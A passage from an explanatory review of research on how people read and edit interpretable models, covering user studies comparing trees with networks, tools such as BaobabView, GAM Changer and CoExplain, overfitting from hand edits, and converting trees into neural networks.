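Piltaver and colleagues found that people use smaller models more easily, and Huysmans and colleagues mostly found the same. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2018) dispute the assumption that shorter models are therefore more interpretable. They collected about 3,000 judgments on rules and found no strong preference for short ones. They also point out that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether their students knew anything about the subject of the data. The students may have done better with small models because they lacked that knowledge.

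Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same experiment. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare trees and rule sets from several algorithms. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that larger models can be easier to understand, because they show more steps and features for each decision, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models are harder to understand.

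Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for both plausibility, which is how likely a rule seems to be true, and usability, which is whether a person can apply it correctly to a case. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected judgments of plausibility, while the "classify" and "explain" tasks measure usability. The heart tree predicts heart disease for everyone aged 50 or over with a maximum heart rate below 150. A nurse can apply that rule in seconds, but a cardiologist may think it far too crude to believe. A longer rule that also mentioned chest pain and cholesterol would seem more like a real diagnosis but would take longer to apply.

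Experts who edit a tree may make it larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a tree-learning algorithm's rules as too short. With an editing tool, those experts could have added the questions they thought were missing. The additions could make a tree more convincing to its editor but harder for everyone else to use.

### Tests that compare trees with networks

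Two experiments asked people to work out the output of both a tree and a neural network by hand. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) used models that move a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each of 15 participants received a tree, a network and a decision list, which is a lopsided tree where a "yes" to any question leads directly to a leaf. For each model, participants predicted what it would do in five situations and then rated how understandable and usable it was.

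Participants in Silva and colleagues' experiment found the network less pleasant to use, rating it significantly lower than the tree and the list, and they took significantly longer with it. Silva and colleagues did not report how many predictions were correct, so the experiment does not show that people misread the network more often.

In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), Paleja, Silva and colleagues had twenty university students use a tree and a network, in random order, to predict which task a simulated scheduler would choose. With the tree, the students gave significantly more correct answers, worked significantly faster and gave higher ratings for understanding.

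Paleja and colleagues also tested other designs for the network. People were not significantly faster with a tree than with a network that scored each possible task separately, but they were still more accurate with the tree. The numbers in this part are uncertain because the supplement gives a total of 35 responses but lists groups of 14, 11 and 15 people, which add up to 40.

### How small the networks were

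Both teams had to simplify their networks a great deal before anyone could work through them by hand. Silva and colleagues used a network with no hidden layer between its inputs and outputs, left out the curve that a unit normally applies to its total, and reduced each weight to one of two values. The result was a linear model, which few people would call a deep network, with a single weighted sum for each possible action. The cart problem has four inputs and two actions, so the reader had eight weights to deal with.

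After the questionnaire, Silva and colleagues showed participants the network with its real weights, still without a hidden layer. Participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had received that version.

Paleja and colleagues trained both kinds of model at the smallest size that gave nearly perfect accuracy. They then rounded the network's weights and the tree's thresholds to the nearest 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points but let people finish the survey in a reasonable time.

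These simplifications favoured the networks, so the experiments probably understate how much easier a small tree is to work through than a realistic network. Even the tiny heart-disease network in the first section needs 320 multiplications for each patient, while the heart tree needs at most three comparisons. At five seconds each, the multiplications alone would take about 27 minutes, or 58 days for a network with a million weights.

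People obviously can't do this, which limits what such tests can add. In practice, an expert would run the network on a computer, change an input and see what happens to the prediction. Neither experiment let participants do that. The trees were also small, so the results do not test Lipton's claim that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Testing that claim would require comparing a tree with hundreds of leaves to a network with a few units.

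The participants also had no reason to know the subject the way a physician knows medicine. Both experiments came from the Georgia Tech group that developed the methods used to produce the trees. A repeat by an independent team, with working experts and trees of realistic size, would be much stronger evidence.

### The same rules as a tree, text or program

A larger experiment from the same group included no network. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues recruited 231 people online and showed them the rules that a simulated self-driving car follows on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw the same rules in one of four formats: a tree, a plain text description, a modified text with simpler language and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements.

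Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and stating how confident they were. Afterwards they repeated the predictions with the rules in front of them. The main score compares the two rounds:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

In each round, *c* is the confidence in an answer, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If someone answers wrongly about a clip with a confidence of 0.6 and then, after reading the rules, answers correctly with the same confidence, that clip adds 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 to the score. With four clips, the total can range from −8 to 8.

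The tree helped people most overall. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text and got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right. People with the program scored about 1.4 points higher than those with the modified text.

Participants with little computing experience, by contrast, scored about 2.2 points higher with the modified text than with the tree, and about 1.4 points higher than with the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. These scores matter for editing because many domain experts have little computing experience.

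The tree had an overall advantage in this experiment, but people with little computer science experience did better with text. These findings are hard to reconcile if most participants had little experience, as a fuller account of the experiment suggests. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) states that only 46 of the 231 participants reported some computer science experience. The way the statistical model separates the effect of format from the effect of experience may explain the discrepancy. Until someone repeats the experiment with larger groups at each level of experience, the tree's overall advantage is less certain than its low p-value suggests.

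Participants also rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree, even though the tree gave better predictions overall. Asking experts which format they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one they read correctly. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, respondents strongly preferred a diagram to plain text, but nearly all of them worked in or studied computing, and the text was a printout of the tree rather than a description in ordinary sentences.

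Preferences can also depend on profession, even when everyone understands the model equally well. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports a study in which finance and risk professionals and AI researchers read four versions of models for loans and fraud: an equation and three simplified rules. For every version, participants correctly answered between 92 and 100 per cent of the questions about how a condition affected the prediction. Yet the finance and risk professionals chose a "directional" rule as the most practical in 57 per cent of their assessments, while the researchers chose rules based on points in 72 per cent of theirs. These models were neither trees nor networks, but if the same difference exists for trees, a data scientist may give an editing tool a format that the domain expert would not have chosen.

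## Tools for editing trees and what their builders report

Working out who an edit would affect is slow with a printed tree, so researchers have built programs that do the calculations and redraw the tree after each edit. Most of the evidence about these programs comes from their builders, and it can show that people make sensible edits when they have help. Showing that the edited models do better in use would require tracking them on cases that arrive after the edit, which is much more work than trying out a prototype.

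### What the software has to supply

In *BaobabView*, van den Elzen and van Wijk (2011) give the fullest account of what an editor needs. They listed the requirements before designing their program, and divided editing into growing a tree, optimising its splits and pruning it.

| Task | What the user decides | What the program calculates | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | Which leaf to split, on which feature and at what value | A suggested leaf, feature and value, or a whole branch on request | The mix of classes in each leaf and across the values of each feature |
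| Optimise | Which feature or threshold to change | The tree's errors on the cases used to grow it | A table of errors by class, and the alternative features |
| Prune | Which branch to delete or which leaves to merge | The accuracy that would follow from each deletion | That accuracy, at each split |

Earlier programs mostly helped users grow trees. According to van den Elzen and van Wijk, users of these programs could not change a split without first deleting everything below it. A cardiologist who wanted to lower the age threshold in the heart tree from 60 to 55 would have had to delete the blood-pressure question below it and then add it again.

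Even people with training have trouble when a tool lacks some of this support. *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start* (2022) describes a test of the tree builder in Weka, a free collection of machine learning programs, with 50 university students who had studied machine learning and decision trees for seven weeks. The builder showed only two features at a time, suggested no splits and hid the tree while the user chose a split. It also did not show visually which nodes held many cases or mixed classes.

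### Growing, optimising and pruning in BaobabView

The user of BaobabView grows a tree by first picking a leaf. Each leaf has a bar coloured in proportion to the classes of its cases, so a mixed leaf is easy to spot. The lines between nodes are thicker where there are more cases, so the user can judge whether a mixed leaf is large enough to be worth splitting.

The program then ranks all the features for the cases in that leaf and plots how the classes are distributed over each feature's values. The user can take the top-ranked feature or choose another for medical or practical reasons. The program sets the threshold where it best separates the classes. The user can drag it, and the number of cases of each class on either side updates as it moves. When no feature looks promising, the user can leave the rest of the branch to the algorithm.

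By default, the ranking uses the gain ratio, which is a split's information gain divided by the entropy of its group sizes. The first question in the heart tree has a gain of 0.185 bits and divides the patients 60 to 40. The entropy of a 60/40 division is 0.971 bits, so the gain ratio is 0.185 / 0.971 = 0.19. The ratio is at its maximum of 1 when a split perfectly separates one class from the others, even if that class has only two cases.

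Ranking splits by gain ratio can produce poor suggestions. Van den Elzen and van Wijk describe a node with 2, 28 and 25 cases of three classes, where the algorithm would split off the two. They preferred to separate the 28 from the 25, because splitting off two cases adds little and probably fits noise. Suppose the best split between the two larger classes puts 26 of the 28 and 2 of the 25 on one side, and the remaining 27 cases on the other. Its gain is 0.63 bits, nearly three times the 0.23 bits from splitting off the two cases. But its gain ratio is also 0.63, so it ranks below splitting off the two cases, which has a gain ratio of 1.

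To help users optimise a tree, BaobabView shows its errors in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many cases of each true class received each prediction. When the user points at a cell, the program highlights the nodes responsible for those errors. The user can then change a feature or threshold there, and the branches below and the matrix update immediately. Users may have aims other than accuracy, because one kind of mistake may be worse than another or a feature may be expensive to measure. For example, a hospital might prefer to ask about symptoms rather than order a scan.

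The program uses a separate group of cases, the prune set, to guide pruning. For each split, it calculates how accurate the tree would be on the prune set if the branch below were removed. Splits where removal would raise the accuracy become larger and change colour. The user decides whether to delete a branch, and may know that it describes a rare but real condition.

### Two trees made with BaobabView

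Van den Elzen and van Wijk tried the program on 2,310 small regions from seven outdoor photographs. The task was to label each region as one of seven things, such as sky, grass or cement, using 19 numerical features. They used 40 per cent of the regions to grow the tree, 30 per cent to prune it and the remaining 30 per cent for a final check.

They made the first ten splits within a few minutes, departing from the program's suggestions. When they reached a node where no feature separated the classes well, they let the algorithm grow that branch. In the pruning step, many of the automatic splits turned out to be unnecessary. For comparison, they ran J48, Weka's version of a later tree-learning program by Quinlan, on the same data with default settings.

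| | Tree made by hand with help | Automatic tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (splits and leaves) | 29 | 75 |
| Features used | 6 | 12 |
| Accuracy in the final check | 93.2% | 94.5% |

The accuracy gap is about nine of the 693 regions in the final check, which may be chance. The size gap matters more to an editor. If all the splits are two-way, the 29-node tree has 15 leaves and the 75-node tree has 38. The largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues tested on readers had 11.

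The comparison does not show that a small tree requires human editing, because J48 might have produced one just as small and accurate if it had been set to prune more heavily than it does by default. The builders also did the editing themselves, and they knew the program far better than a physician would.

Their other demonstration began with a tree that J48 had already grown. It uses 17 features to predict which of 22 sites in the body a patient's cancer started in, and it has 154 nodes, 88 of them leaves. To spare users from reading every node, BaobabView can hide the details and draw the patients as streams that run from the top of the tree to the leaves, with one colour per site. The streams for lung and breast cancer stay thick and hardly divide, so the tree separates these patients easily. The streams for rectal and stomach cancer are tangled. Many stomach cancers end in leaves labelled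 "ovary", so van den Elzen and van Wijk advise extra care whenever the tree predicts ovarian cancer.

They then deleted the tree, made the patient's sex the first split by hand, and let the algorithm grow the rest. Each leaf predicts the most common diagnosis among its own patients, so if the records contain no man with ovarian cancer, the new tree cannot predict it for any man. The builders used the new tree to compare diagnoses in men and women, but did not report the accuracy of either tree.

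Three experts in decision trees saw BaobabView and liked it. Its builders called for a formal user study and for tests by domain experts on real problems. They expected a controlled experiment to be difficult because they also wanted to give users insight and confidence, which are hard to measure.

Later programs offer much the same edits. *Interactive Decision Tree Creation and Enhancement with Complete Visualization for Explainable Modeling* (2023) describes one that lets users import a finished tree as a prototype, correct its thresholds and features, and add or remove nodes. In *Guided Decision Tree* (2024), Mohedano-Munoz, Raya and Sanchez say they built their tool because automatic tree learning gives domain experts no way to include what they already know. The BaobabView team had given the same reason 13 years earlier.

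### How hand edits overfit

People who edit trees can overfit, or fit noise, just as algorithms can, by trying many edits and keeping the ones that raise the accuracy shown on the screen.

Suppose that a hundred patients include ten groups of eight whose features reveal nothing about heart disease, so that any prediction for them is right half the time. A cardiologist tries reversing the prediction for each group and keeps the change if it makes more of the eight predictions right. A reversal does this by chance 36 per cent of the time, so the cardiologist keeps three or four of the ten edits. On average, those edits raise accuracy by 11 percentage points on the hundred patients but do not raise it on new patients.

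A cardiologist who has a medical reason for each edit runs less risk than one who experiments, but live feedback makes experimenting very easy. In BaobabView, a user can test dozens of values in a minute by dragging a threshold. Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 14 people a basic rule editor that displayed an accuracy figure during editing, and asked them to try to increase it.

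The usual protection is to hold back some cases from the editor, as the BaobabView team did with its three sets. The prune set could not also provide the final accuracy, because the builders had chosen which branches to keep by how well those branches performed on it. The final set can be used only once. If an editor sees the result and edits the tree again, those cases have become another prune set, and a fair check needs new ones.

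Testing edits on cases set aside for checking protects against noise but not against a misleading pattern that runs through all the records. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would appear in the checking cases too, so removing it would tend to worsen predictions on them. A team that accepts only edits that pass the check could reject the most important correction. When an edit fails, the team has to ask whether the expert has a reason from outside the records to think they are misleading.

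### Interactive trees for rivers and floods

Geoscientists often have such reasons, because physical laws limit what a sensible model can predict. *Integrating scientific knowledge into machine learning using interactive decision trees* (2022) presents a toolbox called iDT (interactive decision trees) and gives biased data as one reason automatically built trees can be physically unrealistic. The first release of the software, *Interactive-Decision-Trees* (2021), lets a scientist change the feature or threshold of a split, relabel a leaf, prune the tree and choose which features matter. The scientist can also group and colour-code the features by physical meaning, which makes it easy to see whether a path depends on, say, climate or terrain.

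Another of its functions creates composite variables, which combine several measurements into one. A hydrologist might divide a region's yearly rainfall by the amount of water that could evaporate there, because the ratio describes dryness better than either number alone. With the ratio as a feature, a tree can express a limit on it as one threshold. A tree that tests rainfall and evaporation separately can only approximate that limit with a series of splits, and moving the limit would mean changing all of them. A hydrologist can also choose a combination that colleagues already know by name.

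iDT's developers report that, in three case studies, it overcame problems with existing trees and gave more interpretable and robust results. Interpretability and robustness are different from accuracy. If the records are biased, a tree that is consistent with the physics may fit them less closely and still be the better model.

The method came out of doctoral research on floods. Sarailidis (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification and attribution in flood risk modelling*, studied a model that estimates flood losses in the Rhine basin from many uncertain inputs. The input that contributes most to the uncertainty differs from place to place, and Sarailidis used an interactive tree to relate these differences to the characteristics of each area. The main characteristics were topography, the degree of urbanisation and the value of residential buildings. The tree was used here to explain how another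 model behaves, and a hydrologist can judge such an explanation partly by whether it makes physical sense. But Sarailidis had developed the method, so this use is little evidence of how well other hydrologists could use it.

### Typed commands

Some people may find it easier to describe a change than to make it with a mouse, so *ChatDT* (Chokki and Frénay, 2024) introduces a small command language. To lower the age threshold in the heart tree, a cardiologist would type something like "set node 2 to age with a threshold of 55". Other commands restrict a split to certain features, exclude features from it, remove everything below a node or limit the depth of the whole tree. The algorithm checks these constraints as it grows the tree and makes a leaf wherever it cannot satisfy them.

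Constraints could in principle still apply after retraining, but these commands identify nodes by number. If retraining replaces heart rate with chest pain at the top of the heart tree, the old command would put the age threshold somewhere the cardiologist didn't intend.

ChatDT also colours each node by its number of cases, to help users find branches that may fit noise. In a demonstration on the standard iris flower dataset, the user removed three nodes because few flowers reached them. In medicine, removing nodes for their size alone is risky. The smallest leaf in the heart tree has eight patients, seven of whom have the disease. Merging it with its neighbour would produce a "no disease" leaf, so the tree would miss all seven and its accuracy would fall from 86 to 80 per cent.

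Chokki and Frénay tested the program with 22 users from a data science course, in sessions of up to an hour. All of them built and changed trees, and the results matched what they had intended. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program an average of 5.8 for ease of use and 6.3 for usefulness. Users also proposed typing requests in ordinary language, and Chokki and Frénay suggested that generative AI could make this possible. The test did not examine whether the edited trees predicted better than the originals.

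### The Griffith experiments

In *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning*, Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022), a group that included researchers at Griffith University in Australia, measured performance as well as opinions. They recruited 104 people online who had a degree, worked in a technical field and could program, so the participants were closer to data scientists than to domain experts. The experiments tested how well participants could use the displays that an editor would work with.

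In the first experiment, participants looked at eight trees, estimated the accuracy of each and picked the leaf most in need of another split. Half of the participants saw nodes coloured by their mix of classes. The colours cut the average time for an estimate from 80 to 49 seconds but did not improve the estimates. They were off by about 18 percentage points without colours and 19 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who misjudge a tree's accuracy this much by eye need a program to calculate it.

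In the second experiment, participants judged whether a particular case would reach a particular leaf. One group used an ordinary diagram of the tree and a table of the case's values. The other used a parallel-coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each feature and draws each case as a line crossing all of them. The plot marked the range of values that the path to the leaf allows on each axis.

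| Display | Correct answers | Average time per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Tree diagram and table of values | 77.5% | 24.0 s |
| Parallel-coordinates plot of the path | 86.7% | 6.7 s |

The plot made the task easier, because participants only had to see whether a black line stayed inside the marked ranges. It is still useful to an editor who wants to know why a patient ended up in a leaf, or how close the patient came to a threshold. But it shows one path at a time, so it doesn't help anyone understand the whole tree. The score for the ordinary diagram is also surprisingly low, since guessing would give 50 per cent and respondents in the study by Piltaver and colleagues classified 97.6 per cent of cases correctly. One possible explanation is that online volunteers take less care than people who treat a survey as a competition.

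In the third experiment, participants watched pairs of videos that showed the same editing task in the group's own program and in Weka's tree builder. Overall, 79.8 per cent preferred the group's program. They had not used either program for the tasks in the videos, so the result reflects which one looked better to them.

### Editing curves instead of splits

Trees are not the only models that people can edit directly. GAM Changer, the program Wang and colleagues built, works on generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature:

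score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here β₀ is a constant, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at the patient's value for the first feature. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds. If a physician raises the age curve by 0.5 at age 85, the predicted odds for every 85-year-old are multiplied by about 1.65. This raises a predicted risk of 10 per cent to 15.5 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 62 per cent.

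Editing a curve in an additive model affects everyone with the relevant value, while editing a split in a tree affects only the patients who reach that split. A correction that should apply to everyone, such as the one for asthma, is simpler to make in an additive model, because a tree may test asthma on several branches. A tree is better for a correction that concerns one kind of patient, such as people over 60 with a high heart rate. Additive models can handle such combinations only through extra terms for pairs of features. Both medical models in the table below allowed up to ten of these terms, and flattening the asthma curve would not change any pair term that includes asthma.

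The sepsis model predicts which children should receive treatment, and the pneumonia model predicts the risk of death among 14,199 patients. Besides the changes to body temperature described in the first section, the physicians' edits included these:

| Model | Pattern in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Risk falls when a child takes over 21 fewer breaths a minute than normal | Keep the risk level below that point | No physiological explanation |
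| Sepsis | Risk wavers between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal | Never let the risk fall as breathing gets faster | Faster breathing should not mean lower risk |
| Sepsis | Risk falls when systolic blood pressure is more than 15 points below normal | Keep the risk level below that point | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
| Pneumonia | Risk drops sharply after age 100 | Use the risk of slightly younger patients | No robust evidence that the oldest patients are safer |
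| Pneumonia | Risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients just below the jump could miss care |
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers the risk | Remove the effect of asthma | The pattern probably reflects better care |

Choosing how to correct a curve also required medical knowledge. For fast breathing, a straight line would have removed the waver, but also a flat stretch between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis, so the physician chose a method that changes the curve as little as possible. The physician left a suspicious jump in the curve for blood pressures more than 95 points above normal. Those readings are probably measurement errors, but it seemed safer to treat them as high risk.

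The two physicians belonged to the research team. In the sepsis session, a physician made the edits while discussing them with three researchers on a video call. In the pneumonia session, a machine learning researcher operated the program and a physician advised. The sessions therefore show what physicians can do with the tool's builders available to help, and a physician working alone might do less well.

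Other fields have since taken up this kind of editing. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) discusses it for a model that finds overshooting tops, the parts of storm clouds that rise above the rest, in satellite images. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies it to a model of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, by changing the curves of well-understood features after training, without retraining the whole model. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model first and then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, so that a team can measure how much the expert's changes reduce accuracy.

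### Safeguards and their limits

GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance after every edit, for all patients, for those in the edited range or for a chosen group such as women. The narrower views can show effects that are hard to see in a model-wide figure. When the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two more errors among 5,000 patients, but both were among the 28 patients the edit affected. The program also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. In this case, sex ranked second among the categorical features.

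The program records every edit in a history, with the time and a note of the reason. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model. One data scientist who tried the program thought the history would help with the documents that auditors require.

Wang and colleagues warn that users could still overfit the model, add a harmful bias or deliberately manipulate its predictions. The program can calculate its live figures from training cases or separate ones, and in both medical sessions the team used 5,000 patients from the training data. Before editing, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.865 on separate test patients and the pneumonia model had 0.853. The team did not report test AUCs for the edited models.

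Even a test on separate patients would have shown little about whether the sepsis edits achieved their purpose. The physician made them to avoid missing children who need care. The records show whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, so accuracy on them measures agreement with doctors' past decisions. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on existing records as secondary and argue for judging an edited model in its intended use. In 2022 they planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time.

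### When editors disagree

The GAM Changer team used the website of a software library for additive models to find seven data scientists, who all built such models at work, to evaluate the program. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. They rated the program 6.1 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all gave it a 7 for enjoyment. All seven had come across counterintuitive patterns in their own models. Two had to remove them because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and some patterns would make no sense to them.

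The seven participants disagreed about what to change. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from zero to 3 per cent of income. Five participants found this plausible, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. But two of those five removed the pattern, one to keep the relationship consistent and the other because they thought people should not suffer for having no debt. Another kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps they considered noise, and a fourth would not have changed it without asking a finance expert. One participant thought retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective than editing it, and another worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked.

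Experts using an editing tool may therefore produce different models from the same data, because their edits reflect their own judgement. One way to limit this freedom is to have experts choose among models instead of changing one. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore thousands of small trees that all perform well on the same records. Users can filter the trees by accuracy, simplicity or the features they use, and compare several side by side. A physician could discard every tree that uses asthma as a feature. But if asthma appears protective in the records, the physician is unlikely to find an accurate tree that treats it as a danger, and would have to edit a tree by hand to get one.

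## An experiment in editing a tree linked to a neural network

An expert who edits a tree by hand normally gives up the neural network. CoExplain, a program that Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, is designed to let the expert keep both. It shows the user a tree distilled from a network, lets the user edit it, and then converts the edited tree into a new network that can be trained further on data.

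CoExplain distills the tree by running a standard tree-learning algorithm on the network's predictions instead of the true outcomes, so the tree copies the network's mistakes too. In the team's main experiment, average faithfulness, the share of cases where the tree and the network agreed, was 97.5 per cent for income, 96.8 per cent for house prices and 96.5 per cent for heart disease. The tree on the screen and the network behind it disagreed on roughly one case in 30 or 40, and a user could not tell which cases by reading the tree. Converting a tree into a network, by contrast, requires no approximation.

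### Converting a two-split tree by hand

Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, showed that any tree that predicts numbers is identical to a particular network with two hidden layers. They traced the idea of building a network from a tree to work from 1990. Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2017), in *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees*, used trees to set a network's starting weights instead of starting from random values. CoExplain's converter builds on their method.

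The left-hand branch of the heart tree, for patients with a maximum heart rate of at least 150, is small enough to convert by hand:

```
Age at least 60?
├─ yes: Resting blood pressure at least 140?
│   ├─ yes: DISEASE
│   └─ no:  NO DISEASE
└─ no:  NO DISEASE
```

The first layer of the network handles the thresholds. Each split gets two neurons, one for each answer, and a neuron outputs 1 if its answer is true and 0 if it is false:

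- a₁ = 1 if age − 60 ≥ 0 (aged 60 or over)
- a₂ = 1 if 60 − age > 0 (under 60)
- a₃ = 1 if pressure − 140 ≥ 0 (140 or over)
- a₄ = 1 if 140 − pressure > 0 (below 140)

The second layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. A path with two questions needs both answers to be true, so the network has to calculate AND. It uses max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 when *p* and *q* are both 1 and otherwise 0. The path for patients under 60 has only one question, so its value passes through unchanged:

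- b₁ = a₂
- b₂ = max(0, a₁ + a₃ − 1)
- b₃ = max(0, a₁ + a₄ − 1)

The output layer has one neuron for each prediction. Two paths lead to "no disease", and a patient needs to match only one of them, so the network calculates OR by adding the paths' values and capping the total at 1. This gives "disease" = min(1, b₂) and "no disease" = min(1, b₁ + b₃).

| Patient | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | Disease | No disease |
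|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 57, pressure 150 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aged 63, pressure 150 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 63, pressure 130 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network gives the same output as the tree for every possible patient. A cardiologist can lower the age threshold to 55 by changing the constant 60 in the first two neurons.

The match is exact only while the first-layer neurons jump from 0 to 1. A jump provides no useful signal for training, because a small change to a constant usually leaves the neuron's output the same. CoExplain therefore replaces the jump with the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold.

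The tree predicts disease for a patient aged 61 with a blood pressure of exactly 140, but the smoothed network predicts no disease. In the network, a₁ is σ(1) = 0.73, a₂ is 0.27, and a₃ and a₄ are both 0.5. The three paths come to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23, so "disease" scores 0.23 and "no disease" scores 0.50. In these units the problem affects only patients very close to a threshold. But developers often rescale a network's inputs, and if ten years and ten points of pressure each count as one unit, the network also predicts "no disease" for a 65-year-old with a pressure of 145.

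Biau and colleagues controlled this by multiplying the input to each curve by a factor. A larger factor makes the curve steeper and closer to a jump. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024), in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, avoided the problem by designing a network that training can adjust directly, that makes exactly the same classifications as a tree, and that converts back into a tree without loss. However, each split in their trees tests a weighted sum of several features. A cardiologist would find "is 0.3 × age + 0.5 × blood pressure at least 90?" much harder to judge than "is the patient at least 60?"

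### Letting the program improve the tree

A user can ask CoExplain to improve a rewritten tree in two ways. The cautious option adjusts only the thresholds, by freezing every number in the network except the first-layer constants. Training might then move "age at least 60" to 57, but it cannot add or remove a question. If the cardiologist is sure about 60, they can lock that split, which freezes its two constants as well.

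The other option can also change the tree's structure. CoExplain adds spare neurons whose weights are all zero, then trains the whole network, including the spares. The trained network no longer corresponds exactly to a tree, so the program has to distill a new tree from it, which loses a little faithfulness. The user sees the new tree next to the old one, with a list of the differences, and can accept all of it or copy only some parts.

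Unrestricted training could replace the user's tree with a completely different one. To prevent this, CoExplain minimises a total of three penalties:

total = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

The first penalty grows when the network gets training cases wrong. The second grows when the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree, and the third grows when the two trees differ in structure. The user sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, labelled similarity of prediction and similarity of structure.

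The program measures structural difference by tree edit distance, the smallest number of single-node insertions, deletions and updates that turns one tree into another. Changing "age at least 60" to "age at least 55" in the heart tree is one update. Removing the blood-pressure question and merging its leaves takes two deletions, one for the question and one for the spare leaf. Adding a question to a leaf takes two insertions.

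Tree edit distance counts operations on the tree, not the patients they affect. Changing the first threshold in the heart tree counts as one operation, and so does relabelling the leaf with ten patients. The clinic's one-number change to its checklist, from three signs to two, comes to 16 operations on the tree before pruning. A high setting on the structure slider therefore keeps a tree looking familiar, but the user still has to check whose predictions have changed. RuleEdit, a related program by Lee and Teo, shows how a new threshold would affect performance before the user commits to it.

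Training also cannot use the distance directly, because the distance changes in whole steps and is calculated from a tree outside the network. Chen and colleagues trained an additional model that takes the network's weights and estimates the distance, and CoExplain uses that estimate.

### What students wanted from an editor

Before building CoExplain, the team tested the basic rule editor with 14 university students from ten fields, including computer science, business and medicine. Each student wrote rules to predict income, house prices and heart disease, starting from a "guideline" tree that the team supplied as background knowledge. The team asked for rules that were more accurate and that the students understood and agreed with.

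These aims conflicted. The guideline trees were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Another followed a guideline tree, but only because it made sense to her.

Such a preference helps when the person is right, as with the physician who knew that asthma does not protect against pneumonia. It is less clearly useful when students reason about house prices. A participant in the later experiment objected to a tree in which more bedrooms led to a lower price, but the pattern could be real, because more bedrooms in the same living area mean smaller rooms. An editing tool lets users change the model just as much in response to either kind of objection.

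Choosing thresholds was one of the students' most common difficulties. They could say that age or blood pressure should matter, but not where to put the cut-off. They often tried values around a first guess to see whether accuracy rose. One student wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was. A cardiologist would know this, but might still be unsure whether a cut-off of 135 or 140 works better for a particular group of patients.

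Repeated editing did not reliably help either. Most students went through several rounds, and one gave up on her rules after four rounds and started again. The students wanted advice on where a tree was weak, but also wanted to keep its main idea. The team designed CoExplain's threshold option, locks and similarity sliders in response to these requests.

### The main experiment

The 43 participants in the main experiment were aged 19 to 30 and between them studied 18 subjects. Fifteen could only read a distilled tree. Fourteen could write and edit a tree by hand, with an accuracy figure to guide them. The other 14 could do the same and also use CoExplain's automatic improvements.

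Everyone worked on the same three tasks. The income task used age, education, marital status, investment gains and working hours. The house price task used bedrooms, bathrooms, living area, building quality and age. The heart disease task used age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate. In each task, the model predicted one of two answers, such as high or low risk.

To create a disagreement between the participants and the model, Chen and colleagues split the income and heart data by sex, and the house data into buildings above and below 50 years old. They used one part of each dataset to produce the guideline tree that participants studied, and the other part, called the original data here, to train the network that the read-only group had to understand. In the heart task, for example, that group studied a tree based on one sex and then had to understand a network trained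 on the other.

Participants saw 20 cases per task. For each case, they predicted the model's output twice, first without seeing the tree and then while seeing it. Next, they saw the model's output and the true answer, and people in the two editing groups could revise their trees before the next case.

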